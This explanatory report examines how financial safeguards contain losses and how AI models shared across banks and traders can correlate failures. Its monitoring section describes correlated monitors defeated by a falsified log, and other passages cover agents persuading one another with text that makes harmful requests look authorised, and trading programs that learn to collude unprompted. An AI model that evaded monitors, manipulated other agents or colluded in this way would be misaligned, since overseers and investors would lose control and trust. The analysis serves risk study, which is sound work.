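The exchanges then cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. According to the CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), more than 20,000 trades were made at prices over 60% away from their values moments before. Cancelling a trade returns the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. Few other sectors can undo a mistake so completely; a surgeon, for example, can't undo an operation.

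But cancellation covers only trades beyond the price threshold that the exchanges set. An investor who sold at half the 2:40 price got no relief, because a 50% fall was too small to qualify. Cancelling trades can also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. If a trader bought shares at a very low price and immediately resold them at a somewhat higher one, cancelling only the purchase would leave the trader owing shares they no longer had.

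Regulators tightened several of these rules afterwards. The SEC banned stub quotes in November 2010, and a new mechanism began to block trades outside a price band for each stock, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* by SIFMA, an American financial industry association. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, has a rule for cancelling trades when many shares are affected at once. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* provides for cancelling trades 30% or more from a reference price, and FINRA and the exchanges agree on the period to review.

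Trading halts cover the whole US stock market, according to the law firm Sidley's summary *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Futures have their own limits. Outside US trading hours, a move of more than 3.5% in S&P 500 futures within an hour triggers a two-minute pause, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

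Falling prices triggered the market-wide halts four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, and the exchanges reviewed them in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Halts should work better against a malfunction than against bad news that is true. If a faulty program has pushed prices down, 15 minutes may be enough for its owner to switch it off and for buyers to return. But if investors are selling because a pandemic has closed businesses, they will have the same reason to sell when the market reopens, as the four halts in one month illustrate.

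These safeguards also need coordination across exchanges. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices had moved sharply, while other exchanges kept trading them as usual. The CFTC and SEC considered whether this gave buyers time to arrive or made the fall worse by sending orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers. They left the question open in their preliminary report.

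### When the loss reaches a bank

A trading firm can fail and leave the market without much effect on most households, but banks hold people's wages and savings, so governments have added further protection.

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes, and it belongs to the shareholders. If a bank has £100 billion in loans and other assets and owes £94 billion to depositors and lenders, it has £6 billion of capital. If a bad credit model costs it £4 billion, the shareholders lose two-thirds of their stake, but the bank can still pay its depositors and lenders in full. A £7 billion loss would leave the bank owing £1 billion more than it owns.

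A bank short of capital may protect itself by lending less, so regulators make banks hold extra capital in normal times, a requirement they can lower in bad times. The Bank of England has kept the UK requirement at 2% of banks' assets, adjusted for how risky the assets are.

Capital doesn't protect a bank from a shortage of cash. Depositors can demand their money today, while a mortgage borrower may have 25 years to repay. If customers hear that an AI model has lost the bank a lot of money, they have a reason to withdraw before everyone else does, even if the rumour is false. Deposit insurance removes most of that reason by promising to repay them, up to a legal maximum, if the bank fails. A company with far more than the maximum in its account still has good reason to withdraw.

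If the withdrawals continue, the central bank can lend to the bank and take its loans as security. This works for a bank whose loans are good but slow to repay. Lending to a bank that has already lost more than its capital only postpones its failure, so the central bank has to judge, perhaps overnight, what the loans are worth. An AI failure could make the loans harder to value if the bank had relied on the faulty model to do so.

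The last protection is resolution, in which a public authority takes control of a failing bank before it collapses. The Bank of England does this in the UK, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually does it in the United States. The authority can make shareholders take the first losses, turn some of the bank's debts into shares, and transfer customers' accounts to a sound bank. If resolution works, customers can keep using their cards.

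Capital puts the loss on shareholders, deposit insurance spreads it across the banks that pay for the insurance, and resolution puts part of it on the failed bank's creditors. The money is still lost, but these groups can usually bear the loss better than a household that has lost its savings, which is why the system can recover.

### How long a large loss can last

If enough banks get into trouble together, recovery can take years. In *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff examined 100 systemic banking crises and measured how long income per person took to return to its pre-crisis level. The average was about eight years and the median about six and a half. In 45% of the cases, the economy began to recover and then shrank again.

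Such harm is recoverable by the definition used so far, because income returns to its old level. But the economy would normally have grown in the meantime. At 2% a year, income would have been 17% higher after eight years. A country that has only just returned to its old level by then is therefore about 15% poorer than it could have been, and may never make up the difference. Some crises also change a country's politics in ways that outlast the economic damage.

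AI caused none of these banking crises. They show how bad a financial failure can become once it gets past the earlier limits, but not how likely an AI failure is to get that far.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) estimates what would happen if investors became much less optimistic about how productive and profitable AI would be. AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 at the time, up from about a quarter in 2022. In the scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because borrowing becomes more expensive and a little over a third because share prices fall.

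This is an estimate of what could happen if investment in AI disappoints. That could happen even if every model worked as its developers intended but earned less than investors had hoped. The 2.2 points therefore cannot be used to estimate the cost of a faulty lending or trading model.

The exercise shows how regulators check whether banks have enough capital. The Bank had already tested UK banks against scenarios at least as severe and found that they could withstand them. It concluded that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten the UK financial system directly, but it was more cautious about a fall made worse by borrowing and by investors crowding into the same assets. It also assumed that the markets for US and UK government debt would keep working well throughout the scenario, and the consequences could be more serious if those markets came under pressure.

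### People whom the limits do not protect

Most of these limits protect lenders, investors and depositors. They do little for an applicant whom a credit model wrongly refuses, because a bank that lends her nothing has no exposure to her and therefore no expected loss.

Suppose a bank's model screens a million loan applicants and wrongly rejects one in 200. That is 5,000 people refused credit that they would have repaid. If the bank would have made £300 on each loan, it has missed £1.5 million in profit, which a large bank might not notice. Many of those applicants will borrow elsewhere, but one may lose a house and another may abandon a business that would have succeeded. The bank may never discover the mistake, since it cannot observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

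Insurance can produce similar harm. The Bank of England found in 2025 that insurers were already widely using AI-based models to set prices and decide whom to cover. If a model overestimates the risk to a man's home and he cannot afford the premium, the insurer loses one customer, but he may lose most of what he owns if the house burns down.

Customers can complain about decisions made with AI, and the Bank of England noted that firms might face legal challenges and have to pay compensation for them. These remedies depend on the customer suspecting an error and somebody at the firm being able to find it. In a 2024 survey that the Bank cites, about half of the responding financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used. The Bank also warned that weaknesses in widely used models could leave some households without a service.

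Such mistakes can do permanent damage to a person without disrupting the financial system, so regulators who watch only bank losses will miss much of the harm.

### The institutions behind the limits

Every limit in finance depends on people to maintain it, except the sum at stake in a simple loan or purchase. Knight's case shows how easily people can fail to do so. The SEC's rule requiring brokers to block orders beyond a set financial threshold had been in force for more than a year when Knight's program went wrong. The firm's own review had concluded that it complied, but had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send orders in error.

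Governments and regulators also choose how much loss banks can absorb, by setting capital requirements. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported that the Bank of England planned to lower the amount of capital that high street banks must hold, the first reduction since the 2008 crisis. The Bank wanted to encourage lending, and stress tests had indicated that banks could survive a crisis scenario. The decision may well be right, but political or commercial pressure can change these requirements.

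More directly, an AI-related failure could damage the protections themselves. In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that recent advances in AI had increased the risk of cyber-attacks and operational failures in finance. It asked firms and authorities to reconsider whether their plans for recovering from a serious attack and coordinating with one another were still good enough. An exchange needs working computers to halt trading and accurate records to cancel trades. A deposit insurer needs the failed bank's list of customers to know whom to pay.

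## How shared AI models weaken those limits

The safeguards in finance also depend on most firms being healthy when one fails, a condition that no institution deliberately maintains. A deposit insurer collects its money from the surviving banks. An authority that takes over a failed bank needs a sound bank to take on the customers' accounts, and a lender that seizes a bankrupt company's offices needs a buyer who can still borrow.

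Suppose a hundred banks each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, an average of one bank fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that all hundred use the same AI model to approve loans, and that they all fail if a fault appears in it and never fail otherwise. The fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The average is still one failure a year, but now all hundred banks fail together about once a century, leaving the deposit insurer with no surviving banks to collect from.

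This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, data or a supplier, or react in the same way. Much weaker links between firms can also greatly reduce the protection that comes from having many firms.

### How correlation defeats averaging

Let N be the number of firms and σ the standard deviation of each firm's loss, which is roughly how far the loss in a given year tends to lie from its long-run average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' losses. It is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The variance of the average loss, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

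variance of the average loss = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The variance of the total loss is the sum of σ² for each of the N firms and ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of firms. Dividing this sum by N² gives the formula for the variance of the average loss.

As more firms join, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, but the second term, ρ, stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss as a multiple of σ.

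| Number of firms | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

If a hundred firms' losses are independent, their average varies a tenth as much as one firm's loss. If the losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the average varies almost half as much as one firm's loss, so a hundred firms give about as much protection as five independent ones, and adding another 900 barely helps.

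Losses in finance were never independent, since a recession hurts many borrowers at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) recounts that the international formula for bank capital already assumes every borrower partly depends on one common factor. A shared AI model therefore matters to the extent that it makes losses more correlated.

Suppose one company sells a credit model to many banks, and the model learned from years in which few restaurants closed. Every bank that uses it will charge restaurants too little interest, and all of them will lose money when restaurants start to fail. If each bank had built its own model, some would have made this mistake and others the opposite one. A bank that suddenly won most of the restaurant business would also have had a reason to check its prices. Banks with the same model quote similar prices, so they don't get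 this warning. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit.

The likely loss after each default can rise too. The bank with the £100 million property loan expected to lose only £40 million in a default because it planned to recover the rest by selling the company's buildings. If a dozen banks are selling buildings in the same month, prices fall and it may lose £60 million instead.

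Shared models also take away a remedy for people whom a lender wrongly refuses, which is to borrow from a competitor. If three lenders each reject one good applicant in 200, and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one good applicant in eight million. If the lenders share a model and it makes the same mistake each time, they will all refuse one in 200.

### When one failure causes the next

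Firms can also fail in sequence. A bank that collapses stops repaying the banks that lent to it, and one of those may collapse in turn. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures, including the initial one. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20, so a small change in R can greatly change the total when R is close to 1. Once R reaches 1, the sum has no upper limit, and only intervention or the size of the network limits the damage.

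Some chains still die out early by chance, and even one that keeps spreading eventually reaches firms that have already failed. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard formula for randomly connected networks, S = 1 − e^(−RS), where S is the share of the network that a chain reaches if it keeps spreading. That share is 31% at R = 1.2 and about 80% at R = 2.

A shared model can raise R without changing any of the links between banks. A bank with £6 billion of capital that has lent £3 billion to another bank would survive if that bank failed and repaid nothing, because it would still have £3 billion of capital. But if both banks used the same faulty credit model, the lender may already have lost £4 billion on its own customers. It would then have only £2 billion left, and the same £3 billion loss would make it fail too. The shared model makes it more likely that other banks are already weak when the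 first one fails.

AI agents could also add new links. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that can pass on technical faults, for instance through shared passwords, and can also persuade one another by sending text that makes a harmful request look authorised. In one of their examples, the technical links alone give R = 0.8, so no large chain develops. Persuasion adds 0.4, which takes R above 1 and makes a large chain possible. A company that checked only its technical links would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded to do something harmful then spreads the problem through both kinds of link. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the threshold changes if it doesn't.

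Dividing the network into separate groups can limit how far a chain spreads. With R = 2, a chain that starts in one place reaches about 80% of an undivided network but only 5% of one divided into 16 equal groups. This protection fails if chains start in every group at once, as they could when all the groups run the same model.

### A loss that more agents do not reduce

Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board. Their paper, dated 22 August 2026, is preliminary, and they state that its views are theirs alone. They chose its numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from real markets. The results therefore show what follows from certain assumptions and do not forecast how much an AI failure would cost.

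Nagaraj and Lee estimate the harm from an agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the agent's reach, meaning how much the agent can affect. This is close to the formula for expected loss on a loan. They then consider many agents that run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for their own uses.

In the main example, each agent's own mistakes cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per period. There is also a 3% chance of a common shock, such as a bad update to the model, which adds 1 unit of harm for every agent. The average harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03, or 0.18 units.

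An average conceals the bad periods, so Nagaraj and Lee look at the mean harm in the worst 5% of periods, a measure known in finance as expected shortfall. With very many agents, individual mistakes average out to about 0.15 in every period. The shock occurs in three periods out of a hundred, and all three are among the worst five. The expected shortfall is therefore

0.15 + (3/5 × 1) = 0.75

This expected shortfall is more than four times the average harm, and adding agents does not lower it. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew. A simulation of 2,048 agents with the shock gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about actual banks.

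The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the shock hits every agent. It is still useful because companies often keep spare systems in case one fails, and a spare copy of a faulty model has the same fault. A better measure is to install an update on a few agents first and wait before updating the rest. If the shock reaches only half of the agents, its contribution to expected shortfall falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

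### The limits of monitoring

Companies could also monitor their agents to catch failures, but monitors can share weaknesses too. If N monitors make errors with variance σ² and correlation r, the variance of their average reading is σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r], the same formula as for firms' losses. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same activity log. The fifth adds almost nothing, because a falsified log would give all five the same false information.

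Their stronger result is about harm that nobody can undo. If irreversible events occur at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring does not change this figure and that only prevention does, by putting the dangerous action out of the agents' reach, which lowers Λ.

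The conclusion that monitors cannot prevent the harmful action depends on two assumptions and follows almost directly from them. The first is that the action takes no time, so it is complete before a monitor can respond. The second is that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, so nothing the monitors do while the agent is running can change it.

Nagaraj and Lee recognise that many actions take longer. If a payment waits an hour before it becomes final, a monitor that needs ten minutes can stop it. They count such a delay as prevention because somebody has to build it into the system beforehand. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means the claim that "only prevention works" depends partly on how they divide prevention from monitoring. The delay is useful only if something is monitoring the payment during that hour. They also say that monitoring is decisive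 for reversible harm.

Their example from finance is an oversized trade. They recommend a hard limit that blocks the order before it reaches the exchange, since a completed trade cannot be undone. The recommendation fits Knight Capital, whose staff watched the unwanted positions grow on a screen that had no way to stop them. But exchanges cancelled thousands of completed trades after the flash crash, so completed trades can sometimes be reversed. When they can't, the loss is usually money, which other money can replace. Nagaraj and Lee make the related point that bank capital works because it is in the same unit as the loss it has to cover. Their result applies more strongly to a deleted database or a leaked secret than to most trading losses.

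### How much firms already share

Central banks have begun to measure how far financial firms depend on the same AI systems. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), discussed this in her speech *Where AI risks meet* on 1 October 2026. According to the Brussels Times, she said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks, broadly the largest ones, were already using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. That figure shows wide use, but the banks may use different systems, and they may use them for tasks as different as translation and lending.

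According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), ECB research published on 18 November 2026 drew on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and other recent studies. The researchers found that firms relied on a concentrated group of AI model and cloud computing providers, which could expose them to shared risks even if they used the technology for different tasks. If a bank uses a model to detect fraud and a fund uses it to choose investments, a fault can disrupt both on the same day. Surveys of this dependence cannot measure how much damage a provider's failure would do. The researchers also warned that the results are hard to compare because the surveys used different definitions and questions.

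A supplier can also withdraw a working model. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and European users abruptly lost both. Lagarde said that access to one, a general-use model, returned some weeks later, while the other remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Any European bank that had built a service on one of these models would have lost access to it at the same time as its competitors. ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026) reports her argument that Europe's access to tools vital to its financial resilience should not depend on a switch that somebody else controls.

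The Bank of England had raised a similar concern in 2025, that disruption at a provider could become systemic, especially if firms could not switch quickly to another one. The speed of switching matters as much as the number of providers, because a bank without a tested alternative may lose a service for weeks rather than an hour.

Outside suppliers already cause a noticeable share of banks' ordinary technology failures. About one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). The ECB still thought large providers could make banks more resilient, because these providers often have better AI models and more expertise.

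A simple example shows why both claims can be true. Suppose a hundred banks with separate systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and that a shared system would reduce this to 0.5%. The expected number of failures falls from one a year to one every two years, and each bank is right to think it is safer. But five or more banks with separate systems would fail in the same year only about once in three centuries, while all hundred banks on the shared system could fail together once in two centuries. A bank choosing its supplier has little reason to consider this risk of joint failure, because most of the added danger falls on others. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that firms linked by contagion spend too little on prevention.

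### Whether AI traders act alike

Markets need people who disagree, because if everyone decides to sell a falling share, nobody will buy it until the price has fallen much further. In 2025 the Bank of England warned that more advanced AI trading strategies might lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, making a shock worse.

By the summer of 2026, the Bank of England was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out whether AI agents can cause herding, in which traders follow one another. Sarah Breeden, one of its deputy governors, described the work at a conference in Portugal, according to cash.ch's *KI-Agenten können laut Notenbankerin die Marktvolatilität in Stressphasen steigern*. The three institutions were also considering how authorities could respond, including with market-wide trading halts or emergency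 switches for use when faulty AI models cause a crash.

Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that repeated a classic study of financial professionals with large language models in their place. Each participant had a private signal about an investment and could also follow others' choices. The models followed their own signal in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants follow the crowd despite their own information, accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

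This result is reassuring about herding, but it does not show that markets full of such models would be safe, because the experiment gave participants different private signals. In a real market, thousands of copies of a model might receive the same news report at once and all sell. Their trades would be almost perfectly correlated even though none of them was following the others. Breeden warned of this danger, that agents would respond similarly to the same inputs.

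Two other findings from Hansen and Lee weaken the reassurance. When they told the models to maximise profit, as a bank presumably would, the models began to join profitable cascades, though not readily. And when they reversed the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, about a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, even though the instructions still gave the correct probabilities. A habit like this could go unnoticed until an unusual event triggered it in every firm using the model.

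The type of AI also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to compare large language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error to favour the actions that have brought the best rewards. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour like a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Varied behaviour should reduce correlation, but it also makes it harder for a supervisor to predict what the agents will do in a crisis.

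Programs may even learn to coordinate without being instructed to. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied this in simulated markets, and Lagarde cited research in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating. Suppose two programs both have information that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy heavily, the price rises at once and neither earns much, so each earns more if both buy slowly. By trial and error, each program may learn to buy slowly as long as the other does too.

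Collusion mainly transfers money from other investors to the programs' owners, and Lagarde mentioned market manipulation and distorted prices as the dangers. Collusion is a different problem from a crash, and firms that quietly share profits might keep a market calm for years. The simulations are relevant here because they show that separate programs can come to coordinate without a common owner or any exchange of messages. They are weaker evidence about real markets, where conditions change and new competitors arrive, so programs have less chance to settle into a pattern.

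### Limited autonomy and different models

Most of these dangers would arise only if firms gave AI more authority than they do now. Lagarde reported that only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI full or partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades. The Bank of England said in 2025 that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used, and Breeden said in 2026 that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. If a person has to approve each trade, there is time to notice that something is wrong.

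That is a strong reply to the claim that AI could cause a market crash today, but it is weaker as a general reassurance. The 5% is a share of managers, not of the money they manage, so a few very large firms could matter more than the figure suggests. Lagarde and Breeden both expected that the use of autonomous agents could increase. Human approval also doesn't make decisions independent of one another. If fifty analysts ask the same model to summarise a company's accounts, and the model overlooks the same debt each time, all fifty may approve the same bad investment.

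A second reply is that firms can use different models. The Bank of England noted that the high cost of building advanced models favours a few suppliers, but that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, could have the opposite effect. To work out how much this would help in Nagaraj and Lee's example, suppose their agents are divided equally among several models, each with an independent 3% chance of a shock.

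| Number of independent models | Mean harm in the worst 5% of periods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| Very many | 0.18 |

Adding a second model helps only a little, because each shock affects half as many agents but shocks come almost twice as often. Ten models remove about three-quarters of the excess over average harm. These figures assume that the models fail independently, which may not hold even for models from different companies, since they may have been trained on much the same text or run in the same data centre.

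Nagaraj and Lee also show that firms could use entirely different models and still suffer together. This version has no common shock, but each agent gives some weight to what the others are doing, 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods when markets are under stress. Mean harm is 0.17 overall and 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods. The agents become more alike when differences between them would be most useful. But Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that AI agents defer to one another more under stress, and suggest testing it by repeating the herding experiment with less time or with conflicting signals.

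AI's effect on markets also depends on how the people it replaces behave. Human traders panic together, read the same newspapers and copy one another's strategies, and in Hansen and Lee's experiment the professionals herded more than the models. AI therefore makes markets more fragile only if its shared errors add more correlation than its lower tendency to herd removes. No published figure for ρ in markets with many AI agents establishes which effect is larger. The answer may differ between lending, where a vendor's model can misprice loans for years, and trading, where firms have a strong commercial reason to differ from their competitors.

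### Larger crises or only faster ones

Banking systems have collapsed almost completely without AI. Iceland's three largest banks all failed within days of each other in October 2008. The hundred banking crises that Reinhart and Rogoff examined were also correlated failures, caused by shared exposure to risks such as falling house prices. A faulty AI model could be a new common cause, but it can't make banks lose more than they and their creditors have at stake, and past crises have already come close to that limit in single countries.

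An AI failure could be larger if it struck more countries at once. Iceland was able to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and its neighbours, but if banks worldwide depended on a few models made in the United States and China, the countries that might have helped could be in trouble too. Even so, when the 2008 crisis hit America and Europe together, their central banks could still lend in their own currencies. The factories, houses and skills an economy depends on also survive a banking collapse, which is why income eventually recovers.

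The argument that AI could make a crisis faster is stronger. Trading agents can place faulty orders faster, but the people who have to stop them react no faster than before. If AI agents also managed companies' cash and moved it at the first sign of trouble, a bank could run out of money before the central bank had finished valuing the bank's loans. The damage from bad lending would not speed up in the same way, because a mispriced 25-year mortgage may take years to lose money, however quickly a model approved it.

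Authorities could also respond to a crisis in the wrong way. The Bank of England is adopting AI in its own work, including on financial stability. If a central bank valued banks' loans with the same model the banks use, it could repeat their mistake when deciding which banks to rescue. It can avoid this fairly easily by having a separate valuation method in place before a crisis.

The damage might be worst outside the banks. In November 2026 the ECB judged that euro area banks were well placed to absorb shocks, with strong profits, solid capital and ample cash, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The ECB was more worried about parts of the non-bank sector, such as some investment funds, where safeguards are less developed. Most funds have no deposit insurance and cannot borrow directly from the central bank.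 If many investors ask for their money back, a fund has to sell assets, and every other fund using the same model may be trying to sell the same ones.

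## How harm in finance can reach other parts of society

A financial crisis can weaken the rest of society, for instance when people who have lost their savings vote for a party that wants to end democracy. A single event can also harm banks and other sectors at once, as when a large power cut stops card payments, trains and hospital equipment. A government can prevent the first kind of harm by keeping its banks sound, but this would not protect other sectors from a power cut.

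### Elections after financial crises

Most of the evidence that financial crises damage other systems concerns politics. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014, and 103 systemic banking crises, though its classification of extremist parties is reliable only from 1919 onwards. Far-right parties won an average of about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties made no significant gain.

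The three economists also found that, allowing for economic growth and inflation, the far-right vote share was 4.9 percentage points higher in the years after a crisis than in all other years. For the period since 1950 the difference was 3.8 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. For 1919 to 1938 it was 4.5 points, but the margin of error was so wide that the true figure could be zero, and Germany and Italy accounted for part of the rise. A separate method, which follows each country from the start of a recession, showed the far-right share rising by about 30%. That would take a party from 6% of the vote to about 8%, so the estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the method.

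To test whether hard times alone turn voters to extremists, Funke and colleagues compared financial crises with ordinary recessions and with unusually deep recessions, in which the economy shrank by an average of almost 6% a year without a banking crisis. Politics changed much less after either sort of recession than after a financial crisis. In *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), they suggest that voters may forgive a slump that follows a war or an oil shock but blame a banking crisis on bad policy and favouritism. Bank bailouts are also very unpopular.

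Governing also became harder. Parliaments split into more parties, government majorities shrank, the average number of anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, and riots doubled. Ten years after a crisis, however, the far-right vote was no longer significantly different from its historical average, and only the larger number of parties in parliament seemed to last.

These comparisons make it harder to blame the recession alone, but they don't prove that the banking crises caused the change, because crises don't occur at random. A weak government might supervise its banks badly and also lose voters to extremists. A banking crisis and extremist gains would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Funke and colleagues say that their estimates need not be read as causal.

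Their far-right category is also broad. It includes both the Nazis and the Norwegian Progress Party, which rose from 3.7% of the vote in 1985 to 13% in 1989, after Norway's banking crisis. Norway remained a stable democracy. A rise of four or five points in the far-right vote is therefore weak evidence that a country will become a dictatorship or attack its neighbours.

### A failed bank and the Nazi vote

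A study of one country can get closer to identifying cause by comparing places that a bank failure hit hard with places it mostly spared. *Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for Germany, whose second-largest bank, Danatbank, failed in July 1931. A large textile company had gone bankrupt owing Danatbank a sum equal to 80% of the bank's equity.

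Germany's central bank could do little to help because its reserves were low and the gold standard limited how much it could lend. France might have supported it, but France and Germany were quarrelling over a proposed German-Austrian customs union and over First World War reparations. So the outside help that usually makes a banking crisis recoverable didn't arrive, and customers began withdrawing money from other banks as well.

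Doerr and colleagues used records of bank branches and the banking connections of 5,610 companies to identify towns that depended on Danatbank. Incomes in those towns fell by 7.8 percentage points more than the average fall of 14 points. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by up to 2.9 points more there than elsewhere, about 15% of the party's average gain. In towns with a long history of antisemitism, Danatbank's presence added about 6 points to the Nazi vote.

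Doerr and colleagues looked at earlier elections to check whether the towns were already heading in this direction, and found that those connected to Danatbank had not been moving towards the Nazis any faster than others before the bank failed. Companies that borrowed from Danatbank had not been more indebted than customers of the other large banks. Because the bank had also expanded during the 1920s and might have taken on financially weak customers, the researchers repeated the analysis with its connections from before 1921 and got almost identical results. Any other explanation would need a cause that began to affect these particular towns in the summer of 1931.

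Dresdner Bank, another large lender, failed in the same crisis and did similar economic damage, but the Nazi vote did not surge in the same way in the towns that relied on it. Newspapers had singled out Danatbank and its leading manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish, and the Nazis presented the crisis as proof that Jews controlled finance. Lost income was evidently not enough to produce the full effect, which also depended on whom people blamed and whether they were already inclined to believe the accusation. If a faulty AI model ever caused a banking crisis, the political consequences might also depend on whether voters blamed a software company, their own government or a foreign country.

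The study shows convincingly that the failure of one bank, Danatbank, helped the Nazis in the towns that depended on it, but it cannot show how much the whole crisis helped them nationally. If the panic had also added, say, five percentage points to the Nazi vote in every German town, a comparison between towns would not detect that increase. The study also does not establish that Hitler would have failed to take power if Danatbank had survived, since unemployment, government spending cuts and much else were also driving voters away from the older parties.

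German banking recovered, but some of the harm to people was permanent. Towns that had depended more on Danatbank had more attacks on synagogues in 1938 and deported a larger share of their Jewish residents.

### What the studies leave out about war

Doerr and colleagues measured votes and persecution within Germany. They did not test for a link to war, so their results don't establish that banking crises lead to wars between great powers, even though the Nazi government started the Second World War in Europe. One case also can't show how often the sequence repeats. The United States had a similarly severe slump at the same time and remained a democracy.

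Funke and colleagues cannot fill this gap. They excluded 1914 to 1918 and 1939 to 1949 because elections were rare or abnormal in those years, and the outcomes they studied were votes, protests and government stability. They found that most effects fade within ten years, which is mildly reassuring, but a war that began in that time would not end just because the political effects had faded.

Great-power wars are so rare that better data could not easily settle whether financial crises make them more likely. Suppose the chance of one starting is 1% in an ordinary year and 1.5% in a year after a crisis. A researcher using a standard statistical test would need nearly 8,000 independent years of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Any figure for the effect of a financial crisis on the chance of such a war is therefore a judgement.

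### One attack on several sectors

Central banks have recently given more attention to the danger that an attacker could use advanced AI against computer systems that banks share with other parts of society. Such an attack could begin outside finance. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned about this danger in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. In the letter, published on 31 August (FSB, 2026), he called cyber risk the most immediate concern raised by frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

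Bailey wrote that frontier AI models might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). An attack could then undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a few technology providers. Bailey wanted firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and to be able to rebuild their most important systems from scratch. He also pointed out that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of advanced models (Dayanc, 2026).

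Other authorities had reached similar conclusions that summer. In its July warning about cyber-attacks, the Bank of England attributed part of the increased risk to uneven access to AI. A bank with the best model might find its own weaknesses first, while a bank without it might face a better-equipped attacker. The trade association UK Finance (2026) concluded from the same report that firms could have less time to fix weaknesses before somebody exploited them.

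In June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the European Union's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning about AI models that can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems (*Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models*, 2026). Its supporting report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), warns that the number of serious weaknesses discovered could overwhelm the people who have to fix them. It also acknowledges that there is little data on how these models perform in the real world.

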